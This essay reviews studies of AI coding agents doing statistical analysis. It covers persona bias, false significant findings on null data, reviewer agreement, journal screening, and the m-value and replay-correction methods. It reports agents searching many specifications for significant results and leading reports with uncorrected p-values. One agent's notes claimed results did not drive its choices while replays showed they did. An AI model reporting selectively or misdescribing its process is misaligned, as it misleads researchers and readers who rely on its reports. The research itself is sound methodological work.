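Because the agents logged every model, Miao and colleagues could see when the personas' results diverged. In the first round, the opposing agents got almost the same results on all four questions. The gap widened each round as the agents chose different models to try next, and again at the end when each agent chose its main finding. On every question, the chosen model's result leaned further towards the persona's belief than the average result from the tenth round.

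Two agents' notes on the immigration data illustrate the first stage. Both agents had fitted simple regressions and found slightly lower support for welfare where there were more immigrants. The anti-immigration agent recorded this as a consistent negative effect. The pro-immigration agent wrote that the approach "likely suffers from cross-country confounds" and planned to adjust for fixed differences between countries and between survey waves.

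The pro-immigration agent's objection is a good one. Countries with many immigrants differ from others in many ways, and a careful analyst would worry about that whether the result was positive or negative. The bias is in applying the objection only to an unwelcome result. Across all the models that the agents logged, adjusting for fixed differences between countries made a positive estimate somewhat less likely, so the adjustment was not a trick to get a positive answer. But an agent that objects to its results keeps trying other analyses, and this one had nine more rounds.

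Other choices did shift the estimates towards the persona's side. The odds of a positive estimate were about a tenth as high in models that used the stock of immigrants as in models that used another measure, and about five times as high in models that used the flow. The pro-immigration agents' odds of using the flow were about twice those of the anti-immigration agents, and they used the stock less often. Both measures are legitimate, so a reader who saw only the final model would have no reason to object.

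The gap remained when Miao and colleagues fixed the question in advance by telling every agent to estimate the effect of the immigrant stock on one combined score. It also remained when they replaced Claude Code with Codex running GPT-5.4.

Miao and colleagues never told an agent to favour a conclusion, as they stress, but their prompts did more than mention a belief. The pro-immigration persona advised the agent to approach empirical analysis from that perspective and to trust its own judgement about which findings were credible. Each of the ten rounds then began by telling the agent to recall its perspective. An ordinary user who mentions an opinion once applies much less pressure.

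The difference in pressure might explain why Alizadeh and colleagues' biased prompt had so little effect. Their agents received the belief once, planned before seeing any results, and had to report on all six programmes. Miao and colleagues' agents could look at 100 results and keep one. But the two experiments also used different models, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

### The same personas on newer models

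Gunsilius and colleagues separated the two explanations in November by repeating the immigration part of Miao and colleagues' experiment with the original prompts, first on the original model and then on two newer ones. The table shows how many agents found a significant effect in the direction of their persona, and the difference between the two sides' average z-statistics. A negative difference means that the anti-immigration agents reported more negative results on average, as expected from their persona.

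| Model | Anti-immigration agents | Pro-immigration agents | Difference in average z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, original experiment | 12 of 17 | 9 of 17 | −4.2 |
| Sonnet 4.6, repeated | 13 of 18 | 9 of 19 | −4.5 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | None | None | +0.4 |
| GPT-6-Luna | None | None | +0.2 |

The effect reappeared almost exactly with Sonnet 4.6 and disappeared with the other two models. The prompts and the ten-round procedure were the same, so the difference must come from the models or the software that runs them. The result doesn't show what changed in the models' training. It covers only two newer models and one of the four questions, and with about 40 runs per model, the true rate could still be as high as 9 or 10 percent.

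While repeating the experiment, Gunsilius and colleagues found that the data file in Miao and colleagues' replication package assigned some respondents to the wrong country and that some outcome columns held answers to other survey questions. Anyone who reran the package would have analysed this mislabelled data. They rebuilt the file from the original surveys and used it for the table above. With the faulty file, the difference for Sonnet 4.6 was −3.8, so the errors did not create the finding. They suspect the errors arose while Miao and colleagues were preparing the package, after the original analysis.

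Gunsilius and colleagues also cite a study, co-written by Miao's co-author James Zou, which found that most published findings about language models disappear or weaken within 15 months. The persona effect did so in about four months. The reassuring result should be treated with caution too, since the next models may behave differently again.

### A compelling finding where there is none

Gunsilius and colleagues' other experiment produced the rates of 54 to 98 percent used earlier to calculate likelihood ratios. They simulated 100 randomised trials of an imaginary employment programme. Each trial had 2,000 participants at four sites, with half of those at each site randomly assigned to the programme. The data included nine outcomes, such as employment, earnings, debt and psychological distress, each measured after 6 and 12 months. The programme had no effect on any of them.

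The request was mild. It said a team needed one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate its next study, and encouraged the agent to explore the data. It also asked the agent to explain its choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was. The codebook specified the general method, a regression of an outcome on programme membership, and left the agent to choose the outcome, follow-up date, sample and exact model.

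| Agent | Datasets on which it reported a significant effect |
|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |

If the 18 outcomes were independent, testing each one once would produce at least one significant result in about 60 percent of datasets. The outcomes are related, so the true figure is lower. An agent could therefore reach Opus 5.5's rate by testing each outcome once, but GPT-6-Luna must have searched further, for instance among subgroups or different sets of control variables.

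Simulated data might make agents more likely to report false effects than real data would. Gunsilius and colleagues therefore took data from three published studies and ensured that the treatment could have no effect, either by shuffling who had received it or by inventing a treatment that never took place. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result on 99 of the 102 resulting datasets.

The agents partly disclosed their search. Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol corrected nearly all of their significant findings for the number of tests they had run, typically between 312 and 378 by their own count. But the p-value they returned as their finding was never the corrected one. Depending on the agent, only 7 to 25 percent of the reports with a significant finding gave the corrected figure in their opening, and 31 to 85 percent opened with no concrete reason for doubt. Someone who read only the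 opening would get the wrong impression, even though the information was often further down.

### Significance without a side

Personas did not change GPT-6-Luna's conclusions in one experiment, but in another it reported a nonexistent effect in nearly every dataset. These results are compatible because the first experiment compared opposing personas to test whether an agent is biased towards the user's side, while the second used data with no effects to test whether it is biased towards significant results.

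Suppose, hypothetically, that six defensible analyses of one dataset give z-statistics of −2.6, −1.9, −1.2, −0.8, −0.5 and −0.3. An agent that picks results to please its user would report −2.6 to an opponent of immigration and −0.3 to a supporter, and the difference would reveal the bias. An agent that picks the most striking result would report −2.6 to both. The difference would then be zero, as it would be for an agent that chose one analysis before seeing the data.

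Gunsilius and colleagues wrote to GPT-6-Luna as a researcher at a pro-immigration think tank who wanted to lead a policy brief with the most compelling finding. The agent fitted the same regression for each of the six programmes, and all six estimates were negative. It chose support for the unemployed because that had "the clearest negative estimate", although the think tank is unlikely to have wanted this finding. Support was 4.6 points lower on a 100-point scale where the immigrant share was 10 percentage points higher (p = 0.012).

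In 13 of 20 runs of that request, the agent led with the same negative result. When the request came from the opposite side of the debate, it did so in 11 of 20 runs. The agent wrote in its notes that the comparison of programmes was a "breadth check" and that the results were not driving its decisions. Yet when Gunsilius and colleagues reran the agent on random subsets of the countries, it chose this analysis more than twice as often in subsets where the result was significant as in those where it was not.

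The wording of the request seems to matter as much as the model. In the persona experiment, nobody asked for a compelling finding, and the newer agents' z-statistics stayed so close to zero that few can have been significant in either direction. Those agents sought significant results when the user asked for something compelling, which is a natural request from a researcher with a deadline.

Even that request does not always have the same effect. Gunsilius and colleagues gave agents the data from Card and Krueger's 1994 study, which compared fast-food employment in New Jersey and Pennsylvania after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. They asked each agent for the most statistically compelling finding it could justify. GPT-6-Luna analysed about 3,000 random subsets of 150 restaurants. It could count employees in several ways and choose whether to adjust for the restaurant chain. It chose each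 of the main options 2 to 12.6 times as often when that option gave the lowest p-value.

The agent also had default choices, such as counting non-managerial staff in full-time equivalents, which it did 39 percent of the time even when another measure would have looked more significant. Models that reviewed these analyses judged nearly all of them sound, as one would expect if the agent was choosing among reasonable options for a bad reason.

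Sonnet 5.5 refused to pick the most compelling result from the same data, because "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". Its choices did not detectably depend on significance. It sometimes recognised the famous dataset, which might have made it more careful, but it behaved the same way after Gunsilius and colleagues disguised the data. Yet the same model reported significant effects on 74 percent of the datasets that had none, so a user who reasonably trusted it after seeing one refusal would have been mistaken.

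The evidence that newer agents do not take the user's side is weaker than the evidence that they seek statistically significant results. In the think-tank test, all six estimates the agent first looked at were negative, so it had no striking positive result to offer a pro-immigration user. It might have favoured the user if the data had contained an equally significant result in each direction, but Gunsilius and colleagues did not test that case.

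## Reviewers, readers and the growing supply of AI-made analyses

When an AI analyst fits a hundred models and reports one, its readers usually see only that one. A good reviewer might still notice a problem with it. Miao and colleagues tested this with the 160 main findings that their agents with opposing beliefs had chosen.

### Whether reviewers object

The reviewers received a structured summary of each analysis that listed the outcome, exposure, people included, control variables, model and method for calculating standard errors, which is about as much detail as a typical publication gives. They had to judge whether the analysis contained an error so serious that nobody should trust its estimate.

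An AI reviewer, running on a different company's model than the agents used, passed 137 of the 160 analyses (86 percent). Its pass rate did not differ significantly between the opposing personas on any of the four questions, so the review did not remove one side's conclusions more than the other's.

Miao and colleagues also gave 40 of the analyses to people with doctoral-level training in statistics. Three people rated each analysis without knowing that an AI had produced it. At least two of the three passed 31 of the 40 analyses (78 percent), and the average reviewer passed 69 percent.

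The experts agreed only weakly. Their agreement score was 0.30, where 1 would be perfect, which implies that two experts gave the same verdict about 60 percent of the time. Two people who passed 69 percent of the analyses at random would agree 57 percent of the time, and a majority of three such people would pass 77 percent, almost exactly the panel's 78 percent. The panel's figure is therefore weak evidence that the analyses were sound, and better evidence that experts who see one summary cannot agree on what counts as a serious error.

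Unaided agents might also have done worse. Before the review, another agent had checked each script and, where necessary, repaired its significance test.

The experiment doesn't show whether selected analyses look different from typical ones, because the experts rated only final choices. The AI reviewer's results on the immigration question give a hint, since it also reviewed the other models that the agents had logged, including those of agents with no stated belief. Roughly 73 percent of about 6,000 models passed that review and a basic check for usable numbers, so the selected analyses seem to have done at least as well as the rest.

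Nobody asked the reviewers whether an analysis looked as if it had been selected from many, and none of them saw the code. The code might have exposed a mismatch between the summary and what the agent did, but it would not have exposed the search through other models, because each agent's final script reproduced only the model it had chosen. A log of all 100 models would have been much more useful, but Miao and colleagues did not test how well reviewers would use one.

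### Errors that reviewers can find

Reviewers have a better chance of catching ordinary errors, which leave traces in the code. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta, Marcoci and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT as they liked, and some had to let ChatGPT lead and could not read the article or the code themselves. Every team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a published paper, look for coding errors and propose two further robustness checks.

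| | Humans only | Humans with ChatGPT | Led by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Teams that proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

A major error was one that could affect the estimate, such as a mistake in constructing the main variable.

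The trial took place between February and November 2024, and the teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Its 37 percent figure is now out of date as a measure of what AI can reproduce. In the 2026 benchmark of social science papers, Claude Code completed 93 percent of the tasks correctly without human help.

The finding in the second row may stay relevant for longer. Teams without AI found more than twice as many major errors as teams that could consult ChatGPT, although both groups reproduced the results about equally often. Perhaps people with an assistant read the code less closely, but the trial was not designed to explain the difference. A stronger assistant might find the errors itself, which would close the gap.

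*Can AI do replications?*, by the economist Michael Wiebe, provides some evidence on newer models. Wiebe had found ten problems in a 2021 paper by Enrico Moretti on whether inventors produce more patents when they work near many others in their field. He gave GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 the paper and the relevant code, asked about each result in turn, and graded how well they identified those problems. The table shows five of the ten.

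| Problem | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsorted data, so a variable meant to track change over time compared different cities | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Faulty merging of files, which gives a different dataset on each run | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Missing terms in a comparison of small and large clusters | 1/10 | 10/10 |
| Extreme transformation of citation counts, and a faulty adjustment for co-authors | 7/10 | 4/10 |
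| A robustness check that cannot address the problem it was meant to address | 3/10 | 3/10 |
| **Average over all ten** | **5.8** | **5.9** |

Both models did best at finding coding mistakes that can be spotted with little knowledge of the subject. They did worse at noticing that a check could not serve its purpose. Results also varied between attempts. GPT-5.2 caught the missing terms in an earlier attempt but not in this one. A commercial paper-checking tool, refine.ink, averaged 2.3, though it processes a whole paper at once and is not designed to evaluate code.

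The test covered one paper, and its grader already knew the answers. Wiebe made the task easier by directing the models to each result but harder by not letting them run the code. He measured only missed problems, so the test does not show how often the models would object to a sound analysis. OpenAI has also released stronger models since then.

Even a perfect score would not show that the models could detect selection, because all ten of Wiebe's problems were present in the paper or its code.

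### What readers take from open data and code

Some readers never check anything and rely on signs of quality. Experiments can measure how much these signs affect trust by attaching them to studies at random, so better research cannot explain any extra trust.

*Do Open-Science Badges Increase Trust in Scientists* reports experiments in which badges mostly raised trust. An open-data badge means that someone could check the analysis, but the readers in these experiments had not checked it and did not know whether anyone else had.

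Other signs have less effect. Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues (2026), in *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, showed people fictitious court cases with short summaries of memory research. Participants reasonably had more confidence in a study with about 1,000 people than in one with about 10. Telling them that the study was preregistered made no difference, either to people with doctorates or to laypeople. None of the cues changed their judgements of guilt.

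Wiechert and colleagues also review earlier experiments, whose results were mixed. In one set, academics and the public both rated researchers who followed open practices as more reliable. In another, telling people about scientific reforms did not restore the trust they had lost after hearing about failed replications. Survey results are more consistently positive. *Credibility of preprints* cites a Pew survey in which most US adults said they trust findings more when the data are public, but what people say they value may differ from what affects their trust when they read a study.

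None of these experiments isolated the effect of a script that runs. Rosman and colleagues studied open code together with open data and materials, and badges can reward open analysis scripts among other things. The idea that runnable code gives a selected analysis false authority is therefore an inference, though a plausible one given the badge results and the way some researchers describe their habits. *Perspectives from India* (2023), a set of interviews about credibility, describes one participant who looked for a paper's source code when evaluating it, ran the code, and also tried it on new data, which is a much better test. But the null result for preregistration is a reason not to assume that every mark of openness impresses readers.

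### How many AI-made analyses there are

Nobody has counted the AI analyses that were chosen by searching through many, because the search usually leaves no trace in the paper. But researchers have counted papers of a kind that is easy to produce by searching. Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles*, looked for papers that linked a single factor to a single health condition using the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), a large US health survey whose data anyone can download. They found an average of four a year from 2014 to 2021, and 190 in 2024 by 9 October.

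Suchak and colleagues were concerned that many of these papers used only some of the available survey years without a clear reason and did not correct for the number of associations a researcher could have tested. With hundreds of factors and conditions to pair, many links will be statistically significant by chance alone. The surge coincided with the spread of chatbots, but the number of papers does not establish how much of the work AI did.

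In the Autonomous Policy Evaluation project at the Social Catalyst Lab, AI agents write complete papers that estimate the effects of policies from real data, with no human guidance. The economist Scott Cunningham collected 651 of these papers to study how agents present their findings, according to Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35*. The agents routinely do their analyses with R scripts, so a script is no longer a sign that a person took care over the analysis.

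Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026. It found that 81 percent had used AI in their research, but only 20 percent used a coding agent more than once a week. The share using one that often was 39 percent among economists, 25 percent among political scientists, and 6 percent or less in public health, education and communication.

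These figures could be too high or too low. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, recruited respondents for a study that offered them free access, and the offer probably attracted people who were already interested. But the survey did not count people who used agents only through desktop apps, and adoption has had nine months to grow.

In one survey, users of coding agents had posted about 75 percent more working papers over the previous six months than other researchers in the same discipline and at the same career stage, but they had not submitted more papers to journals. They may have been more productive before they adopted the tools, so the survey cannot show that agents caused the difference. If agents did cause it, the extra analyses were reaching readers as working papers that no reviewer had seen.

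Journals are also receiving more papers. Submissions to the management journal *Organization Science* have risen 42 percent since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and their quality has fallen, according to its editors' analysis in WashU's *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals* (2026).

### What cheap searching does to editors

Editors of economics journals expect authors to show that a result survives a series of robustness checks. These checks used to be informative partly because they took work. An author looking for 50 favourable checks for a false claim would have had to run many unfavourable ones too.

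Nic Fishman and Gabriel Sekeres estimated in a 2026 working paper how much AI agents change this. The blogger dyb summarizes their main figures in *Editorial Screening when Science is Cheap*. An agent reproduced a paper's baseline result in 14 minutes, about 172 times as fast as the fastest human reanalysis in a comparable project, which took 40 hours. The median paper in their sample reported 50 regressions. To keep false claims at 5 percent of accepted papers, an editor would now need to ask for about 7,000 regressions.

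Fishman and Sekeres present the figure of 7,000 checks as an absurdity, to show that counting checks no longer works, and do not want journals to ask for that many. The factor of 172 is rough because it comes from one timing of one AI system, and a human reanalysis may include more than reproducing the baseline result. In their model, a stricter significance threshold would not help much, because researchers would search for longer.

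Sekeres's *Optimal Editorial Screening Under Cheap Testing* gives a simpler version of the argument. Suppose a check comes out favourable 80 percent of the time if the claim is true and 5 percent if it is false, and an editor publishes any paper with three favourable checks. Authors run as many checks as they can and submit the favourable ones. With ten or more tries, an author whose claim is true almost always finds three. The table shows what happens with a false claim if the checks are independent.

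| Checks the author can afford | Chance of finding three for a false claim | Editor's confidence in a paper with three, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 99% |
| 20 | 8% | 93% |
| 50 | 46% | 69% |
| 100 | 88% | 53% |
| 200 | 99.8% | 50% |

The submitted paper looks the same in every row, so an editor who does not know how many checks the author ran cannot tell which row applies.

Sekeres proposes that the editor choose the checks. If the editor picks one at random from a list of reasonable analyses settled before anyone saw results, a favourable outcome is as strong evidence as a planned test. It raises the probability that a claim is true from 50 to 94 percent, however many checks the author ran privately. A single random check can therefore be stronger evidence than three that the author selected.

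The real gain would be smaller, because checks on the same dataset overlap. If chance has produced a pattern that shows up in most specifications, a random check will probably show it too. Random audits are good at catching results that only a few specifications support. They also depend on the list, and Sekeres stresses that the model does not cover authors who help write the list, or who try many hypotheses and submit the one that does well on it.

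Editors could instead ask for more ambitious papers, with more data or more parts to the argument. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) models this strategy formally. Asking for more work separates strong researchers from weak ones when the work takes the weak ones much more effort. As drafting gets easier, that difference in effort shrinks. Editors can still identify strong researchers by asking for even more, but reviewers then have to read it all, and their time is as scarce as before.

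If the number of places in good journals stays roughly fixed, acceptance rates will fall. The blog post *The productivity shock coming to academic publishing* (2026) suggests that editors may then rely on names and institutions to decide what to read, and that tired editors may reject good papers by mistake. Briggs, in *As AI Lowers the Cost of Research*, expects the number of plausible papers to grow with AI capability, while direct replication grows only as fast as people can collect new data. He also expects papers whose theory and statistics have both been fitted to the data, which would make them seem coherent to reviewers as well as giving them low p-values.

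### The same cheapness makes checking easier

The computer scientist Jessica Hullman, in *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, writes that AI agents can also help reviewers. Few reviewers have the patience to work through someone else's messy code, but an agent will do it for every submission. She argues that anyone can now turn a paper into a multiverse analysis by asking an agent to reproduce it and then vary the analysis choices. If journals did this routinely, authors would find it much harder to pass off fragile results as solid.

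Reproducing one study costs about $365 on average at ten leading economics journals, according to research cited by Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, and the American Economic Association spends about $750 per article on data editing. By comparison, the system in *When AI Analysts Disagree* assessed whole papers, including a multiverse for each, for $28 to $96 and two to five hours of agent time per paper. Gao and Xiao's agents ran 62,409 specifications for 323 finance papers, far more than any panel of referees could run.

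Checking an analysis still costs more than searching for one. One of Miao and colleagues' runs fitted 100 models for $1.68, so the $56 median cost of an assessment would pay for about 33 such runs. The comparison is rough, because those agents started from prepared data and did not write a full paper. The difference in cost also matters less than it seems, because an author may discard dozens of runs but a journal has to assess only the one submitted.

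Deciding what a check's results mean is harder than running the check. Hullman asked Claude Code to reproduce one of her own papers and build a multiverse analysis around it. This was much faster than doing it herself or asking a student. But the agent summarised the multiverse by the share of significant results, which readers tend to mistake for the probability that the finding is true.

Hullman developed this objection in a later paper, *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* (2026), which separates two uses of automated checks. Some establish that a paper is what it is presented as, for example that its citations exist and its code produces its numbers, and she supports using AI for those. Others use signs such as robustness or preregistration to rank papers by scientific value, and she thinks developers have adopted them without explaining what they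 show.

She illustrates the problem with a model based on 100 psychology replication studies. An imaginary reviewer must decide whether to flag a result, knowing whether it was significant and whether an exact replication succeeded. Both facts help the reviewer judge whether the original study had a strong enough signal relative to its noise, but neither helps in deciding whether the original effect had the right sign. About 78 percent of the effects had the right sign, and even when both facts are unfavorable, a wrong sign is never more likely than a right one, so the reviewer's decision stays the same.

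One common answer is to let AI raise concerns and have human reviewers decide how much weight to give them. Hullman doubts that this is enough, because people tend to rely too heavily on automated advice when they lack the time to verify it. Reviewers already leave a lot unexamined. In an analysis she cites of 201 articles in PLOS journals, only 14 percent had a review that mentioned looking at the preregistration.

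Hullman expects authors to adapt too, by running the automated checks throughout a project so that the paper passes by the time they submit it. Many will fix real problems this way. Others could test several claims, drop those that fail and submit one that holds up across most of the multiverse. The published script would reproduce that multiverse perfectly but leave out the dropped claims.

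## Methods that measure or correct for the choice of analysis

Critics cannot examine the failed analyses that an author drops, but they can now have AI agents produce similar ones. Two methods from 2026 use agents this way. Miao and colleagues measure how unusual a reported result is among the results of acceptable analyses of the same data. Gunsilius and colleagues estimate how strongly an AI analyst's choice of analysis depended on the result, and adjust the p-value accordingly.

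### The m-value

A p-value concerns what would happen if researchers collected new data and repeated the same analysis. The *m-value*, short for multiverse value, concerns what would happen if they kept the data and chose another analysis. It is the chance that an acceptable analysis, drawn at random, gives a result at least as extreme as the reported one. The two-sided version is:

```
m = 2 × min( Pr[T(A) ≤ t], Pr[T(A) ≥ t] )
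```

Here t is the reported result, usually a z-statistic, A is an analysis drawn at random from the acceptable ones, and T(A) is its result on the same data. Suppose a paper reports a z-statistic of 3, and 20 of 1,000 acceptable analyses give 3 or more. That share, 0.02, is smaller than the share giving 3 or less, so m is twice 0.02, or 0.04. The doubling puts m on the same scale as a two-sided p-value. If authors picked acceptable analyses at random, 5 percent would get an m-value below 0.05.

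Nobody has a complete list of acceptable analyses, so Miao and colleagues have agents sample them, a procedure they call Agentic Bootstrap. To study whether immigration affects support for welfare, they pooled all the models logged by their 40 agents with opposing personas and by 20 neutral ones. Other agents then repaired faulty significance tests and rejected analyses with serious errors, which left 4,392 of more than 6,000 models. The sample cost about $100 and can be reused for any paper on the same question and data.

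The central 95 percent of the z-statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so an analyst could report a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one and still pass the review. The central 95 percent of the effect sizes spanned a range about 2.8 times as wide as the average 95 percent confidence interval of a single analysis, which means that the choice of analysis created more uncertainty than sampling did for this question.

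Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 analyses by 42 of the human teams that had studied the same data. The m-value was below 0.05 for 13.5 percent of these analyses and below 0.01 for 1.8 percent. If the teams had drawn their analyses at random from the agents' collection, the shares would have been 5 and 1 percent. Among statistically significant analyses, 40 percent of the human teams' and 16.7 percent of the agents' had an m-value below 0.05.

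Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting, but it has other possible explanations. About a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never produced, so some may look extreme only because the agents' sample was too narrow. Also, only the agents' analyses had to pass a review. Standard errors that are too small inflate the z-statistic, and the m-value cannot distinguish that mistake from selection. One human analysis had a z-statistic of −12.2, which gave it an m-value of 0.03.

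The m-value also depends on which agents supply the analyses. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that adding an extremely anti-immigration persona would put more negative results into the collection, so a strongly negative finding that had looked extreme could look ordinary even with the same paper and data. Miao and colleagues acknowledge this and say that users must fix and report the agents, personas and prompts. When they rebuilt the collection with Codex, 93 percent of the human analyses stayed on the same side of the 0.05 threshold. This is reassuring about the choice of model but does not test the choice of personas.

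A common analysis can still be a poor one. Paper E in Gao and Xiao's assessment of ten management papers used a regression that is standard for its design but has a known flaw. If most agents also used that regression, an analyst would get a small m-value for correcting the flaw.

A large m-value also does not mean that the analyses agree. In the immigration data, any z-statistic between −5.3 and 2.9 has an m-value above 0.05, so if someone tried different analyses until one gave a z-statistic of −2.5, their result would look typical.

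### The replay correction

Gunsilius and colleagues' method uses the fact that an AI analyst, unlike a person, can start again with no memory of what it found. They demonstrate it on the report that GPT-6-Luna wrote for an imaginary pro-immigration think tank. The agent's main finding was that support for the unemployed was lower where the immigrant share was higher, with a p-value of 0.0123. The method has four steps:

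1. The agent analyses the full data once and leaves a script that reruns its chosen analysis.
2. A program draws random subsamples, in this case 16 of the 46 countries with all their respondents, and runs the script on each. A subsample counts as favourable if the script gives a p-value of 0.0123 or less.
3. A fresh copy of the agent gets the original prompt and one subsample, and chooses its own analysis. Gunsilius and colleagues did this for 500 favourable subsamples and 500 others.
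4. After committing to its analysis, each copy sees a description of the original one and reports whether the two are the same.

The copies chose the original analysis on 79 of the 500 favourable subsamples (15.8 percent) and on 32 of the 500 others (6.4 percent). If *a* is the first share and *b* the second, the corrected p-value is:

```
corrected p = (p × a) / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)
            = (0.0123 × 0.158) / (0.0123 × 0.158 + 0.9877 × 0.064)
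            ≈ 0.030
```

To see why this works, imagine 100,000 datasets in which immigration and support are unrelated. The original analysis would give a p-value of 0.0123 or less in 1,230 of them by chance, and the agent would choose it in 15.8 percent of those, or 194. It would also choose it in 6.4 percent of the other 98,770, or 6,321. The agent would report it 6,515 times in total, and the p-value would be 0.0123 or less in 194 of those cases, or 3 percent.

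The agent was about 2.4 times as likely to choose the analysis when the result was favourable as it was overall, a ratio Gunsilius and colleagues call the selection multiplier. If the two rates had been equal, the correction would have left the p-value at 0.0123. The finding remained significant after correction, even when they allowed for the limited number of replays.

The copies have to behave as the original agent would with new data. Ordinary resampling can include the same respondent twice, which an agent might notice, so Gunsilius and colleagues drew subsamples without repeats. They also updated the sample sizes in the codebook to match, because agents in early trials had noticed the discrepancy and spent time trying to reconcile it.

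### How well the correction works

In one test, Gunsilius and colleagues gave the agent a menu of 108 regressions on the immigration data and told it which of three rules to follow, so they knew exactly how it was choosing. On the full data, all three rules led to the same regression and p-value, so a published script would have been identical in each case.

| Rule the agent followed | Reported p | Corrected p | Exact p |
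|---|---|---|---|
| Report one regression named in advance | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Report the most negative result | 0.026 | 0.035 | 0.038 |
| Report the named regression if it is negative and significant, and otherwise the most negative alternative | 0.026 | 0.366 | 0.350 |

The correction came close to the exact answer each time. The third rule distorted the p-value most because the agent almost never reported the named regression unless it was significant. Under the second rule, the agent chose that regression nearly as often when its p-value was unfavourable as when it was favourable, probably because results from overlapping data tend to be correlated.

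Gunsilius and colleagues also tried the method on the simulated employment programme, where agents were asked for a compelling finding and chose their analyses freely. They then ran new simulations in which the programme did raise employment after 12 months. The table shows how often each approach gave a significant result.

| True effect on employment | Planned test | Agent's own p-value | After correction |
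|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% by design | 98% | 2.0% with 240 replays, 5.1% with 640 |
| 6.2 percentage points | 79% | 100% | 49.5% with 240 replays |
| 9.6 percentage points | 99% | 100% | 88% with 240 replays |

In data from three published studies with no possible treatment effect, the correction cut significant results from 97 to 5.9 percent.

The correction reduces power. With the smaller effect, it missed about half of the real findings, while a planned test would have missed about a fifth. Even so, a significant result is far more informative after correction. Its likelihood ratio was only 1.02 when based on the agent's own p-value, but is about 10 after correction, assuming a false-positive rate of 5 percent. A ratio of 10 would raise a reader's confidence from 50 to 91 percent. In 12 of the 99 datasets with the smaller effect, the agent chose an outcome that the programme did not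 affect, and the correction rejected all 12.

The correction does not change the p-value of an honestly chosen analysis. Sonnet 5.5 had refused to pick the most compelling result from Card and Krueger's minimum-wage data. Its multiplier was 1.00, so its p-value stayed at 0.041. GPT-6.1-Sol's p-value on the same data rose from 0.027 to 0.053.

The most serious limitation is that the method can rerun the agent but not the user. Gunsilius and colleagues assume that the user wrote the prompt without reference to the data. Suppose a user instead reads the agent's first report, sees a promising outcome, and starts a new session with a prompt that specifies that outcome, sample and model. Every copy of the agent will choose the same analysis on every subsample, so the multiplier will be 1 and the p-value will not change, even though the user selected the analysis after seeing results. Running the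 agent ten times and keeping the best report creates a similar problem.

The method also assumes that the agent describes its analysis truthfully and that its code is correct. The agent must also behave similarly on small subsamples and on the full data, an assumption that may fail if a pattern too weak to see in a subsample influenced the original choice. The method does not cover time series or spatial data, because the subsampled units must be independent. When an agent has many options, the copies may never choose the original analysis. This happened in 19 of the 99 simulated datasets without an effect, and Gunsilius and colleagues then treated the finding as not significant.

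### Both methods on one finding

Gunsilius and colleagues also calculated an m-value for the think-tank finding. They collected 811 analyses from 60 runs of GPT-6-Luna, with 20 runs for each side of the immigration debate and 20 for a nonpartisan team. About 12 percent of the analyses had a z-statistic at or below the finding's −2.63, and doubling the unrounded share gives an m-value of 0.23.

| | m-value | Replay correction |
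|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | The data | The agent and its prompt |
| Varied | The analysis | The data |
| Answer for this finding | 0.23, an ordinary result | p rises from 0.012 to 0.030, so the agent was selecting |
| Usable on human analyses | Yes | No |

These answers are compatible. The agent had picked the clearest of six negative estimates, so its choice depended on the p-value, but the choice was still ordinary because many other runs produced results at least as negative. Conversely, an agent that always runs one eccentric analysis, whatever the data, could have a tiny m-value and a multiplier of exactly 1.

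The replay correction is the better tool for a p-value from an AI analyst, because the problem with such a p-value is that the analyst chose the analysis after seeing the data. The m-value instead indicates whether another analyst would have got a similar result. Of the two, only the m-value also works for papers written by people.

Neither method checks whether the analysis supports a causal claim. A corrected p-value of 0.030 is no evidence against the possibility that other differences between countries explain the lower support.

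### Preregistration and new data

Preregistration is meant to prevent selection rather than correct for it later. How well it works depends on how much detail the researchers commit to. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, studied 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. They found that preregistration often came without a pre-analysis plan, a document that sets out the outcomes and methods, or with too little detail to constrain the researchers. In the working-paper version, preregistered studies showed no meaningful difference from the others, but those with a complete plan showed significantly less p-hacking.

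Researchers who write complete plans may also be more careful in other ways, so the plans may not account for the whole difference. The comparison still shows that a registration number alone is a poor reason to trust a result. The evidence comes from trials, where researchers can register before the data exist, but with a public survey, an author could have an agent fit 100 models and then register the best one.

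*Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) is more sceptical of preregistration. It argues that anyone can test the hypotheses researchers left out if the data and materials are public, and that editors can judge a study without seeing its results whether or not it was preregistered. The point about editors is a good one, since authors have little to gain from selecting a result that cannot affect acceptance. The point about public data depends on someone doing the extra tests. Few people did when each reanalysis took days, but cheap AI agents make the argument stronger than it was in 2020.

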